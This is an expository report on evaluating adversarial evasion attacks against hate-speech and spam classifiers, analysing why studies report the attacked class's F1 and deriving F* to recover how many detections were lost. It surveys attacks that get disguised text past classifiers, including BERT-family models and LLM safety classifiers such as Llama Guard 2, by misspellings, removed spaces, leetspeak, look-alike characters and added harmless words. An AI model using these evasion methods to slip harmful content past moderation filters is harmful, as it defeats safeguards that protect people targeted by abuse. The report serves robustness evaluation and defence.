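# Measuring attacks on one class of a text classifier by the fall in that class's F1

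## Text classifiers, their errors and attacks on one class

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed list of classes. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and social media companies use them to find hateful or toxic comments. People who write spam and abuse often get past these programs by changing their wording. For example, they may misspell an insult so that readers still understand it but the classifier labels it harmless. To measure how much damage such changes can do, researchers apply them to texts whose correct classes they already know and compare the classifier's results before and after. They often report the fall in F1 for the one class of text that the attacker wants to get through. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines two kinds of error.

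Classifiers have remained vulnerable to altered text through several generations. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) reports that such text can reduce the accuracy of state-of-the-art toxicity classifiers to near zero. Its own experiments cover BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that researchers commonly adapt for classification, and the much larger Llama Guard 2, which Meta built to screen chatbot inputs and outputs.

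### Scores and thresholds

Most classifiers first compute a score for the text, which their designers usually intend as the probability that the text belongs to the class they are looking for. Someone also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier assigns a text to that class. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page on machine learning for beginners, gives the example of a spam filter that scores an email at 0.75, meaning a 75% likelihood that it is spam. The email goes into the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5 but reaches the inbox if it is 0.8.

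Some services return the score and let the customer set the threshold. One is Google's Perspective, a toxicity scorer that researchers attacked in several older studies. It will remain active only until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

A classifier with a lower threshold catches more hateful comments but also flags more harmless ones. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which the operator shifts the threshold so far that the classifier assigns every input to the sensitive class. No attacker can then escape detection, but the classifier gets every input of the other class wrong.

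### The four counts and what people compute from them

Take a fictitious test set of 10,000 comments, of which 500 are hateful and 9,500 ordinary. (Since no study stands behind these counts, every figure derived from them is own arithmetic.) The hateful class is the one an attacker would want to disguise, so it is the attacked class, and by convention it is also the "positive" class, however odd the word sounds for hate speech. Each comment then falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

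| | Classifier flags it as hateful | Classifier passes it as ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comment | 400 (true positives, TP) | 100 (false negatives, FN) | 500 |
| Ordinary comment | 200 (false positives, FP) | 9,300 (true negatives, TN) | 9,500 |

Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of hateful comments that the classifier catches, here 400 out of 500, or 0.80. Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged comments that are hateful, here 400 out of 600, or 0.667. Precision matters to a moderator reviewing flagged comments because the lower it is, the more of her time goes to false alarms, while the targets of the abuse have more reason to care about recall.

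F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In terms of the counts it comes to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 800 / 1,100 = 0.727.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies closer to the smaller of the two than an ordinary average does, and it is zero if either is zero. A classifier therefore cannot get a good F1 by flagging every comment, which gives perfect recall but very low precision, or by flagging only the two or three most blatant ones. This is the F1 of the hateful class. The ordinary class has its own F1, calculated by swapping the roles of the two classes.

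Accuracy and the false-positive rate both use the true negatives (TN), the large cell in the corner. Accuracy is the share of all comments that the classifier gets right, here 9,700 out of 10,000, or 97.0%. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary comments that it wrongly flags, FP / (FP + TN), here 200 out of 9,500, or about 2.1%.

The formula for F1 does not include the 9,300 true negatives, so F1 would still be 0.727 if the test set held ten times as many. *Evaluation* (2020), a critique of precision, recall and F1, describes them as biased because they ignore how well a classifier handles negative examples and carry over the mix of classes in the test set. Here one flag in three is wrong, even though the false-positive rate is only 2.1%, because ordinary comments outnumber hateful ones by 19 to 1. The share of test texts that belong to the attacked class is its prevalence, here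 5%.

Results on real data can be worse than in the example. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, had paid workers sort 24,802 tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language, and neither. The workers labelled only 5% as hate speech. The best classifier had an overall F1 of 0.90, but for the hate class its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51 (own arithmetic). Precision was low because offensive tweets made up 76% of the collection. The classifier mistook only about 5% of them for hate speech, but that produced roughly 940 false alarms, against roughly 760 hateful tweets correctly caught (own arithmetic from the rounded percentages). To get the four counts from three classes, one treats hate speech as positive and the other two classes together as negative.

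Those tweets were unaltered. A clean score is a metric computed on the unaltered test set, and an attacked score is the same metric computed on the test set after an attack. Studies of attacks report the fall from the clean score to the attacked score.

### Changes that a reader sees through

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to a text that keeps its meaning for a human reader but causes the classifier to assign the text to a different class. Examples include misspellings, look-alike characters, odd spacing, added harmless words and paraphrase. Security researchers call all of these evasion. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) uses the term only for changes to the input of a trained model, not for corruption of its training data.

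The idea of attacking a classifier with altered inputs came to text from image recognition, where an attacker can adjust thousands of pixels by amounts too small for the eye to see. Text is made of discrete units, so a careful reader will often notice that it has been altered. An attack on text is therefore judged by whether the message keeps its meaning. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) sets this standard for disguised hate speech, which the reader should still understand as intended while the detection model gets the class wrong.

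A simple word-based spam filter shows why a trivial change can fool a classifier. The filter gives each word in its vocabulary a weight, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of ordinary mail. It adds up the weights of the words present and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Misspelling a spam word lowers the total because the misspelled form isn't in the vocabulary and so adds no weight. Adding a word typical of ordinary mail also lowers the total, because that word's weight is negative. Neither change would alter a human reader's judgment of the message. Modern neural classifiers compute their scores in a much more complicated way, but they also compare the final score with a threshold.

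Recall, precision and F1 change only when a text's score crosses the decision threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A perturbation that lowers a hateful comment's score from 0.75 to 0.45 turns a true positive into a false negative. One that lowers another comment's score from 0.98 to 0.60 causes a larger drop but changes none of the four counts.

### Why attackers push in one direction

Spammers gain when a filter passes their spam, but neither they nor the senders of legitimate email gain when it flags legitimate email. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) remark in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* that users who post harmless comments likewise have no motive to get them classified as toxic. Pfrommer and colleagues note that spammers try to get spam classified as legitimate, "never conversely", and find the same asymmetry in malware detection, financial fraud, fake news,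 social media bots and the removal of hate speech.

In a test that follows this logic, the researcher simulates a one-class attack by perturbing only the test texts of the attacked class. In the running example, the attack can change only the upper row of the confusion matrix. Comments move from the cell with 400 to the cell with 100, while the 200 and the 9,300 stay the same because neither those texts nor the classifier has changed. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a study of spam filters under attack, reports that the standard filter continued to classify the same proportion of legitimate mail correctly, because nobody had attacked those emails.

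Some attackers want false alarms. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) divides attacks by the error the attacker wants, in a taxonomy that security researchers have since built on. An integrity attack aims for false negatives, as when a virus author wants his virus to pass the scanner. An availability attack usually aims for false positives, as when an unscrupulous merchant wants a security system to mistake a competitor's customers for intruders and block them. In another scenario, the attacker sends a spam filter carefully composed messages while it is still learning, so that it later blocks the victim's normal mail.

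That scenario also suggests why tests that perturb finished texts seldom include false-alarm attacks. An attacker can freely rewrite his own messages but rarely anyone else's, so to get other people's mail blocked he has to use another method, such as tampering with the training data.

A reader cannot tell from F1 alone which kind of attack took place. Suppose an availability attack caused the example classifier to flag 400 more ordinary comments. False positives would rise from 200 to 600, and the F1 of the hateful class would fall from 0.727 to 800 / 1,500, or 0.533 (own arithmetic). Recall would still be 0.80, because the classifier would miss no more hateful comments than before. To work out from a fall in F1 how much more hate speech was missed, a reader must know that the attack did not change how the classifier labels ordinary comments.

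### Where the one-class model comes from

The assumption goes back to work on spam filters in the early 2000s. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Adversary may modify malicious messages but not innocent ones. Adversary gains when Classifier passes a malicious message, loses when Classifier catches one, and receives zero for an innocent message however Classifier labels it.

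Their model also gives a reason for putting the threshold in one place and not another. Classifier flags a message when the odds that it is malicious exceed a ratio of values:

P(malicious) / P(innocent) > [U(pass, innocent) − U(flag, innocent)] / [U(flag, malicious) − U(pass, malicious)],

where U stands for what each outcome is worth to the filter's owner. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, a missed spam −1 and a wrongly blocked email −10. The ratio is then 11 / 2 = 5.5, and the filter should flag a message only when it is about 85% likely to be spam (own arithmetic). Adversary has to push each message below that line, and every change costs him something, if only because a sales pitch that he has mangled too badly no longer sells. He alters a message only if the gain exceeds the cost. He also leaves alone any message that the filter would have passed anyway.

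Dalvi and colleagues assumed that both players know everything about each other, including the classifier's parameters. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and set out to study an attacker who must first learn about the classifier. Their attacker still aims to avoid detection.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, a paper that first appeared in a journal in 2014, turned these ideas into a general procedure for testing. Ordinary evaluation assumes that the data a classifier meets in use will resemble the data its designers collected. An attacker breaks that assumption, and Biggio and colleagues describe how by treating the texts of each class as a mixture:

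p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, A = true) · p(A = true | Y) + p(X | Y, A = false) · p(A = false | Y).

Here X is the text as the classifier receives it, Y is its true class, and A records whether the attacker has manipulated it. The fraction of manipulated texts, p(A = true | Y), can differ between the classes. The formula also allows attacks on legitimate texts, so the general framework is wider than the one-class model. But in all three worked examples, on spam, biometric identification and network intrusion, the fraction for the legitimate class is set to zero.

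In the spam example they set the fraction for spam to one, so the simulated attacker manipulates every spam email in the test set. They trained eight filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000, letting the attacker add or disguise more and more words per message. They measured performance by averaging the share of spam caught over false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, reasoning that blocking legitimate mail does much more harm than letting spam through. Without an attack, the two types of filter performed very similarly. Under attack, the average fell to zero for every filter, with all the spam getting through, after between 30 and 50 changed words depending on the filter.

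The attacker alters the same class in both founding models, but not the same amount of it. In the running example, the attacker in Dalvi and colleagues' model would alter at most the 400 hateful comments that the classifier catches, while the attacker in Biggio and colleagues' spam test would alter all 500 hateful comments (own arithmetic).

Later researchers built the asymmetry into defences as well. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) presents a type of network for malware and spam detection that resists attackers who can only add material, but is slightly less accurate on clean inputs. Pfrommer and colleagues proved guarantees against small changes of any sort, but only for inputs that the classifier has assigned to the sensitive class. They assume that nobody is trying to move other inputs into that class.

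## Why studies report F1 on the attacked class

A researcher who simulates a one-class attack runs the same classifier twice on the same test set and alters part of that set in between. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the classifier and its threshold, and keep both fixed until the end.
2. Run the classifier on the unaltered test set and compute the F1 of the attacked class. This is the clean score.
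3. Perturb the texts of the attacked class and leave all the others as they are.
4. Put the perturbed texts back among the untouched ones.
5. Run the classifier on the whole set again and compute the attacked score.
6. Report both scores.

Suppose an attack in the running example gets 150 of the 400 detected hateful comments past the classifier. True positives fall to 250, false negatives rise to 250, and false positives stay at 200. F1 falls by 0.20, from 0.727 before the attack to 500 / 950 = 0.526 (own arithmetic).

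Putting the perturbed texts back among the ordinary comments changes the result, even though the attack and the number of missed comments stay the same. If the researcher scored the hateful comments by themselves, the classifier would have no ordinary comments to flag by mistake, so precision would be 1 before and after the attack. The clean F1 would be 0.889 and the attacked F1 0.667, a fall of 0.22 (own arithmetic).

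### Seven classifiers and six attacks

Gröndahl and colleagues used this procedure in 2018 on hate speech classifiers that other researchers had published. They rebuilt seven models from four papers, with five designs in total, because they trained one design on three datasets. Two models took short runs of characters as input, and the other five took words. One dataset contained Wikipedia comments, some of them personal attacks, and the others contained tweets. The share of hateful texts ranged from about 6% to 32% (own arithmetic from the class sizes).

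Their attacker wants the model to classify hate speech as ordinary speech. He has complete control over what he writes but cannot see the model's parameters. He has three types of change available, and Gröndahl and colleagues tried two versions of each:

- changes to words, by misspelling or by writing numbers for letters
- changes to word boundaries, by adding or removing spaces
- added words, either common English words or words typical of the harmless texts in the training data.

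Only the last of these attacks requires the attacker to know or guess something about the training data. Testing six attacks on each of seven models took 42 runs, and each run altered the hateful texts in the test set.

The study reports F1 only for the hate class, because the attacks affect texts in that class. The table shows the scores for two of the six attacks. The study's main defence is adversarial training, which means retraining a model on the original training texts plus altered copies of them.

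| Model and data (share hateful) | Clean | Harmless words added | Same attack, after adversarial training | Spaces removed | Same attack, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters, Wikipedia (12%) | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Multilayer perceptron, characters, Wikipedia (12%) | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| CNN+GRU, words, tweets (6%) | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
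| CNN+GRU, words, tweets (32%) | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU, words, tweets (17%) | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, words, tweets (32%) | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression, words, tweets (6%) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Logistic regression adds up weights, much like the simple spam filter described earlier. The other designs are neural networks. Two of them, the LSTM and the CNN+GRU, process the words of a text in order.

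Adding harmless words lowered the F1 of the character-level logistic regression from 0.75 to 0.47 and that of the LSTM from 0.70 to 0.15. Removing the spaces lowered F1 to 0.00 for four of the five word models and to 0.01 for the fifth. The attack cut F1 by more than half in 21 of the 42 runs, all on word models (own arithmetic). Inserting spaces did not lower F1 for either character model.

A score of 0.00 in the table means that the classifier caught no hateful text, but it may be weaker evidence than it seems of how well the classifier recognizes hate speech. A word model treats a comment without spaces as one unknown word, so it puts all such comments in the same class. For these models, that was a harmless class. If a model had learned to associate unknown words with hate, its recall under the same attack would have been perfect.

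Adversarial training brought the LSTM back from 0.15 to 0.69 and the character-level logistic regression from 0.47 to 0.67. It did almost nothing for word models when the spaces were missing, because a comment run together as one word will rarely recur in the training data. In one case it did harm, lowering the word-level logistic regression from 0.45 to 0.30 under the attack with harmless words. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which most of the texts outside the hate class are offensive tweets.

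Scores after adversarial training are harder to interpret than the others, because retraining changes the classifier. Gröndahl and colleagues added altered copies of texts from every class, so a retrained model may also classify ordinary texts differently and produce more or fewer false positives. With numbers written for letters, the retrained CNN+GRU on the 17% dataset scored 0.76, higher than the original model's clean score of 0.69, which suggests that retraining changed more than its resistance to attack. The table has no clean scores for the retrained models, so a reader can't separate the defence's effect on disguised texts from its effect on ordinary ones.

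These are results from 2018, on designs that larger language models have since displaced. The way of measuring has lasted longer than the models.

### Altering a single word

Some of the attacks in that study changed words throughout a comment. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) thought that this probably overstates the danger, because a hateful message also has to remain easy for its intended audience to read. Altering one word at random probably understates the danger, because people trying to avoid a filter don't choose words at random. Aggarwal and Zesch therefore asked three people to imagine trying to get 100 hateful tweets past a filter, and to mark the three words they would disguise in each tweet, in order of priority.

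They used the answers to build a dictionary that gives each word a score, with first choices counting most. The simulated attacker then altered the highest-scoring word in each post. For comparison, they also tested attacks that altered every word of more than three letters, a random word, a word from published lists of hateful terms, or the word that mattered most to a classifier whose inner workings the attacker could inspect.

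They combined these choices with 12 obfuscation strategies, most of which change a word's spelling, symbols or letter spacing. They tested on four datasets in which 6% to 36% of posts were hateful, and trained classifiers ranging from logistic regression to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They report the relative change in the hate class's F1, averaged over strategies and classifiers. A relative change of 0.13 would lower a clean F1 of 0.50 by 0.065, to 0.435 (own arithmetic), so these figures are not directly comparable with the differences between columns in the table above.

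On the Davidson tweets, 6% of which are hate, altering the one word that people would have chosen lowered the hate class's F1 by 0.13, while altering one random word lowered it by 0.03. Altering every word lowered it by 0.16, so the one well-chosen word accounted for about four-fifths of that fall (own arithmetic). The attacker who could inspect a classifier and the one with the dictionary each lowered it by 0.13. Three annotators and 100 tweets are a small basis for a claim about how people disguise hate speech, but the gap between 0.13 and 0.03 is wide.

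The averages combine very different results. The dictionary attack lowered F1 by 0.27 for DistilBERT, the best classifier in the study, but by only 0.05 for one of the other neural networks. The averages also include capitalising every other letter, one of the 12 strategies, which had almost no effect because most of the classifiers converted their input to lower case.

Two unclear points in Aggarwal and Zesch's paper affect how its results can be used. They describe their metric as the "F1 Macro score evaluate on hate-labels", but a macro-average is the mean of the F1 scores of all classes, so it doesn't measure one class alone. The label in their tables and figures is "F1 (Hate)", which suggests that they mean the per-class score. They also write that they applied the attacks to the test set, but not whether this included its harmless posts. If it did, some of the change in F1 could come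 from false positives. For DistilBERT they also plot the fall in true positives, which false positives don't affect.

### The argument for the metric and the objections to it

The reason Gröndahl and colleagues gave explains why they looked at the hate class but not why they chose F1, since recall for that class would have fitted the same reason. A fuller argument has four premises. Attackers alter texts of one class only. That class is usually rare, so an aggregate score mostly reflects the other texts. A classifier can get perfect recall by flagging everything. Researchers already use F1 to compare classifiers on unaltered text, so readers can compare the F1 under attack with existing scores.

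The premise about attackers is well supported for spam and hate speech, but people who aren't trying to evade a classifier also write in unusual ways. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) tests classifiers on misspellings, abbreviations and slang because they are common in social media posts. Ordinary writing can also trigger a classifier. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues found that adding one curse word to "You are great" raised its Perspective toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.82. A test that perturbs only hateful texts cannot detect whether a deployed classifier tends to flag harmless people who write unusually.

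The attacked class is rarer in some datasets than in others. In the running example, where 5% of comments are hateful, an attack that hid every hateful comment would lower accuracy only from 97% to 93% (own arithmetic), which is a good reason to avoid accuracy. But *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of 998 texts, 44% of them hateful, and on that set the same attack would lower accuracy steeply. Rarity is also a problem for F1. If the test set in the running example had equal numbers of hateful and ordinary comments, and the classifier still caught the same share of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged the same share of the ordinary ones, its F1 would be 0.88 instead of 0.73 (own arithmetic). The rarity of the class is therefore a better reason to look at that class separately than to choose any particular score.

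An attack on one class of a fixed classifier leaves the false positives unchanged, so any change in F1 comes from recall. F1 therefore mixes a constant into the measurement, and a researcher could report recall before and after the attack and the false-positive rate once without losing any information. Recall alone does reward indiscriminate flagging, but no one can raise recall that way here because the classifier is fixed.

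The premise is stronger when the classifier changes. Suppose a defender retrains a model and the new version catches every disguised insult, but only because it now flags half of all ordinary comments. In the running example, recall would be 1.0, but F1 would be 1,000 / 5,750, or 0.17 (own arithmetic), far below the 0.526 of the undefended model under attack. F1 is therefore a reasonable choice for the 2018 study's columns on adversarial training, but a less natural one for its columns on the attacks themselves.

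F1 is familiar because researchers already report it for unaltered text, but often they report a different F1. Gröndahl and colleagues compared their models on clean data by macro-averaged F1. On the clean Wikipedia comments, their character-level logistic regression has a macro F1 of 0.86 but a hate-class F1 of 0.75. For the CNN+GRU on the most imbalanced set of tweets, the two figures are 0.70 and 0.43. A reader who compared the published macro score with the hate-class score after an attack would greatly overestimate the damage. The metric's familiarity helps only if the study also gives the clean score for the same class, as this one does.

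### What recent studies report

Researchers still attack only harmful texts, but many recent papers measure the result with something other than F1. *HateBench* (2025) tests hate speech detectors on texts written by language models and simulates an attacker who rewrites hateful texts to get past the detectors. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeats the experiment with newer models. Its table of attack results lists the attack success rate (the share of correctly classified texts whose prediction the attack flips), the quality of the altered texts and the resources the attack requires, but not F1.

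*All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) does not report F1 under attack either, although its title alludes to the 2018 study and its attacks resemble those in that study. Kahu and Ahuja took 20,705 tweets from a hate speech dataset and counted how many left the "toxic" category after a perturbation. Their best result is 86.8%, for an attack on Perspective. That figure includes tweets so garbled that Perspective returned no score; without them it is 79.8%. Although the paper appeared in 2025, its web references date from 2019, so it is weak evidence of current practice.

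Chai and colleagues do report F1 after an attack, along with accuracy, precision, recall and the attack success rate. They generated adversarial versions of test texts from the harmless class as well as the harmful one. They don't say which class the F1 belongs to, but their other figures show that it is an average over both. On a collection of tweets of which 37% are rumours, one version of their detector has a precision of 84.4%, a recall of 85.5% and an accuracy of 85.6% after known attacks. If the precision and recall were for rumours alone, accuracy would have to be about 89%. Averages over both classes are consistent with the reported accuracy, so the reported F1 of 84.9% is a macro-average that corresponds to roughly 82% for rumours (own arithmetic).

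Chai and colleagues' summary of earlier attack studies suggests that F1 was one of several measures in use. Two entries give the damage as a fall in F1, from 82% to 44% for a spam filter in a 2022 study and from 75% to 56% for a hate speech classifier in a 2019 study. The others use accuracy, attack success rate or the area under the curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks texts without depending on a threshold. The summary lists only one or two figures per study, so the studies may report more.

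Studies of classifiers with many categories often report averages. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* sorts texts into five classes and reports a single F1 for all five. Deleting 15% of the characters lowered a standard RoBERTa model's F1 by 21 points, to 76%. *Baszta* (2026) tested a Polish safety classifier that can assign several labels to one prompt, applying six attacks to all 520 prompts of a test set. Macro F1 fell from 0.496 to 0.405 on average, and 8.7% of the individual label predictions changed. An operator worried about one label, such as threats of violence, could not tell from these averages how well the classifier still detects it.

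The older practice has not disappeared. *Calling the Bluff* (2026), on harmful chat dialogue, reports the change in "binary F1", which usually means the F1 of the positive class. Replacing half of the text with its phonetic spelling lowered the score by only 0.0014, and a word-substitution attack succeeded in 6% of cases. Swapping words for others that sound alike raised F1 by 0.011. The paper warns against interpreting this increase as a benefit, because the test used only 500 samples and the paper gives no estimate of the uncertainty.

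*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), a comparison of detectors for fraudulent text messages, probably also reports F1 on the fraudulent class alone, and it shows much larger effects. It gives F1 after each attack and a degradation figure, which matches the relative fall in F1 wherever both are available (own arithmetic). For one detector, XGBoost, the degradation figure reached 0.9877 under the heaviest character disguises. This implies an attacked F1 of at most about 0.012, whatever the clean score (own arithmetic). An average over fraudulent and legitimate messages could hardly fall that low unless the detector also misclassified almost every legitimate message. Even a detector that passed every message as legitimate would still have a respectable F1 on the legitimate class.

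## How many missed texts an F1 drop stands for

One attack that Gröndahl and colleagues tried lowered the F1 of a hate class from 0.75 to 0.47. The classifier lost about 49% of its detections (own arithmetic), more than the 37% relative fall in F1. A reader can calculate the share of detections lost from the two F1 scores alone, because a one-class attack on a fixed classifier changes so little of the confusion matrix.

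### The attacked score

The attack changes neither the false positives FP nor the total number of attacked-class texts, P = TP + FN. Writing F1 in terms of these fixed numbers gives

F = 2TP / (TP + FP + P).

Let a be the detection loss, the net share of previously detected texts that the classifier no longer detects. After the attack it detects (1 − a)TP texts, and its F1 is

F' = 2(1 − a)TP / [(1 − a)TP + FP + P].

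Dividing the numerator and the denominator by TP + FP + P, and using the fact that TP / (TP + FP + P) is F/2, gives

F' = F(1 − a) / (1 − aF/2).

The attacked score therefore depends only on the clean score and the detection loss. Test set size, prevalence and the balance between precision and recall affect it only through the clean score.

The table applies the formula to the running example, which has 200 false alarms. The last column shows F∗, a variant of F1 explained below.

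| Detection loss a | Detected | Missed | Recall | Precision | F1 | Relative fall in F1 | F∗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.667 | 0.727 | 0% | 0.571 |
| 0.25 | 300 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 17.5% | 0.429 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 300 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 38.9% | 0.286 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 65.6% | 0.143 |
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

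Precision falls too, even though the attack doesn't change any ordinary comments. When the attack halves the correct detections, the classifier still raises the same 200 false alarms but makes only 200 correct flags instead of 400. A moderator would have 400 flagged comments to review instead of 600, and half of them would be false alarms instead of a third. Someone who saw only the precision figures might wrongly think the classifier had started flagging more ordinary comments.

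Recall falls in exact proportion to the detections, but F1 falls by less. Its relative fall is

(F − F') / F = a(1 − F/2) / (1 − aF/2).

Since a is at most 1, the bracket in the numerator is never larger than the one in the denominator, so the relative fall in F1 never exceeds a. The fall equals a only if the attack hides nothing or everything. In between, the fall in F1 understates the loss because true positives also appear in F1's denominator. At a = 0.5, the numerator halves from 800 to 400, but the denominator also shrinks, from 1,100 to 900.

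The relative fall in F1 understates the share of detections lost, and the gap is largest for good classifiers. If the clean F1 is close to 1, the gap can reach 17 percentage points, when the attack hides a little under 60% of the detections. In the running example, the gap is at most 11 points (own arithmetic).

A recent test of spam filters for text messages comes close to the worst case. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested several publicly available models, one of which had an F1 of 0.947 on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. On a smaller sample of spam, replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets cut the share that this model caught from 96.4% to 36.0%, a detection loss of 63%. The paper gives no F1 for the attack. If the model lost the same share of its detections on the large test set, its F1 would fall by only 47%, to 0.50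 (own arithmetic).

### F∗, a score that falls in step with detections

A score with a fixed denominator would not have this problem, and a simple transformation of F1 provides one. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F∗*, proposed the transformation for a different reason. Some researchers found F1 hard to interpret and doubted that it made sense to combine precision and recall, or to do so with a harmonic mean. The new score is

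F∗ = F / (2 − F).

With F = 2TP / (TP + FP + P), the denominator 2 − F comes to 2(FP + P) / (TP + FP + P), and therefore

F∗ = TP / (FP + P) = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

F∗ is the share of comments that are both hateful and flagged, out of all those that are hateful, flagged or both. In the running example, 700 comments are hateful, flagged or both (500 hateful ones and 200 false alarms). Of these, 400 are both hateful and flagged, so F∗ is 400/700, or 0.571. F∗ rises whenever F1 rises, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as F1.

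Hand and colleagues noted that researchers may know F∗ as the Jaccard coefficient. A reply to their paper, *F∗, an interpretable transformation of the F measure* (2024), traces the measure to an 1884 article on tornado forecasts. Weather forecasters later called it the threat score and then the critical success index, which is the name the reply recommends, partly because F∗ is easy to confuse with F. In tornado forecasting, as in moderation, nearly all cases are uneventful, and a forecaster should not get much credit for correctly predicting nothing on many days. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) makes the same point about F1 in document search, where one may not want a huge number of correctly rejected documents to inflate the score.

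What makes F∗ useful for measuring attacks is its denominator, FP + P. A one-class attack changes neither term. Only the numerator changes, from TP to (1 − a)TP, so that

F∗' = (1 − a)F∗, and therefore a = 1 − F∗'/F∗.

In the running example, an attack that hides half of the detected comments halves F∗, from 400/700 = 0.571 to 200/700 = 0.286. Dividing the relative fall in F1 by 1 − F'/2 also gives the fraction hidden, here 0.389 / 0.778 = 0.50.

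The conversion also resolves a discrepancy in the earlier example, in which an attack hid 150 of the 400 detected comments. F1 fell by 0.20 when the researcher scored the whole test set and by 0.22 when she scored only the hateful comments. After conversion to F∗, both pairs of scores give a detection loss of 37.5%, or 150 out of 400.

### Working backwards from published scores

The formula applies to the attacks on Gröndahl and colleagues' original models, and the table converts seven of the 42 results. The last column allows for both published scores being rounded to two decimals. All columns except the F1 scores were calculated for this report.

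| Model and attack | F1, clean to attacked | Relative fall in F1 | Detections lost | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters: harmless words added | 0.75 to 0.47 | 37% | 49% | 48–50% |
| Logistic regression, characters: typos | 0.75 to 0.60 | 20% | 29% | 27–30% |
| LSTM: typos | 0.70 to 0.40 | 43% | 54% | 52–55% |
| LSTM: numbers for letters | 0.70 to 0.19 | 73% | 81% | 80–81% |
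| LSTM: common English words added | 0.70 to 0.27 | 61% | 71% | 70–72% |
| CNN+GRU, tweets (32% hateful): common English words added | 0.76 to 0.64 | 16% | 23% | 22–25% |
| Logistic regression, words: common English words added | 0.50 to 0.48 | 4% | 5% | 3–8% |

The correction matters most where the attack did moderate damage. With typos, the LSTM lost more than half of its detections, although its F1 fell by well under half. F1 fell by more than half in 21 of the 42 runs, but the classifier lost more than half of its detections in 24. One of those 24, the LSTM with extra spaces, is so close to half that rounding could have put it over (own arithmetic).

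Rounding matters little when the fall in F1 is large. When the fall is small, as in the last row, the true loss could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, so a third decimal in the published scores would help. A printed score of 0.00 could be anything below 0.005, so up to 0.4% of the original detections by the CNN+GRU in the table could have survived an attack with that score (own arithmetic).

The calculation gives wrong answers if its assumptions fail, and nothing in the result need look odd:

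- The false positives must not change. The earlier attack that only added false alarms lowered F1 from 0.727 to 0.533, which the formula would turn into a detection loss of 36%.
- The classifier must be the same before and after. For the retrained CNN+GRU that scored higher on disguised texts than the original model did on clean ones, the formula gives a loss of minus 16%.
- Both scores must be for the attacked class. For the character-level logistic regression, pairing the clean macro F1 of 0.86 with the attacked hate-class score of 0.47 would raise the apparent loss from 49% to 59%.
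- Each pair of scores must come from a single run. Suppose one attack on the running example hides nothing and another hides everything. The average loss is 50%, but the average attacked F1 is 0.364, which converts to a loss of 61%.

(All four results are this report's own calculations.) A reader who has only the average F1 drop over several attacks can therefore roughly judge the damage, but can't work out the average detection loss.

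### From a share to a number of texts

A detection loss of 49% means that 49% of the hateful texts the classifier caught before the attack now escape, which is fewer than 49 of every 100 hateful texts if the classifier already missed some. The number of newly missed texts is the loss times clean recall times the number of texts in the class. Gröndahl and colleagues report neither precision nor recall for these runs, and F1 alone doesn't determine either.

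Suppose a second classifier detects 333 of the same 500 hateful comments and wrongly flags 83 ordinary ones. Its recall is lower than the first classifier's and its precision is higher, but its F1 is also 0.727. An attack that makes it miss half of the comments it had detected lowers its F1 to the same 0.444, but adds only about 167 missed comments, compared with 200 for the first classifier. The same drop in F1 can therefore correspond to different numbers of newly missed texts.

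F∗ at least limits the uncertainty. Recall is TP / P and F∗ is TP / (FP + P), so recall can never be lower than F∗. For a clean F1 of 0.75, F∗ is 0.60, so recall was between 0.60 and 1. The attack that lowered this F1 to 0.47 must have made the classifier miss between 29 and 49 more of every 100 texts in the hate class, bringing the total missed to between 49 and 69 (own arithmetic). If the study had also reported clean recall, each range would be a single number.

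### Net and gross losses

So far the attack has only hidden texts, but altering a text can also expose it. If L detected texts become missed and G missed texts become detected, the new number of true positives is TP − L + G. The detection loss is

a = (L − G) / TP,

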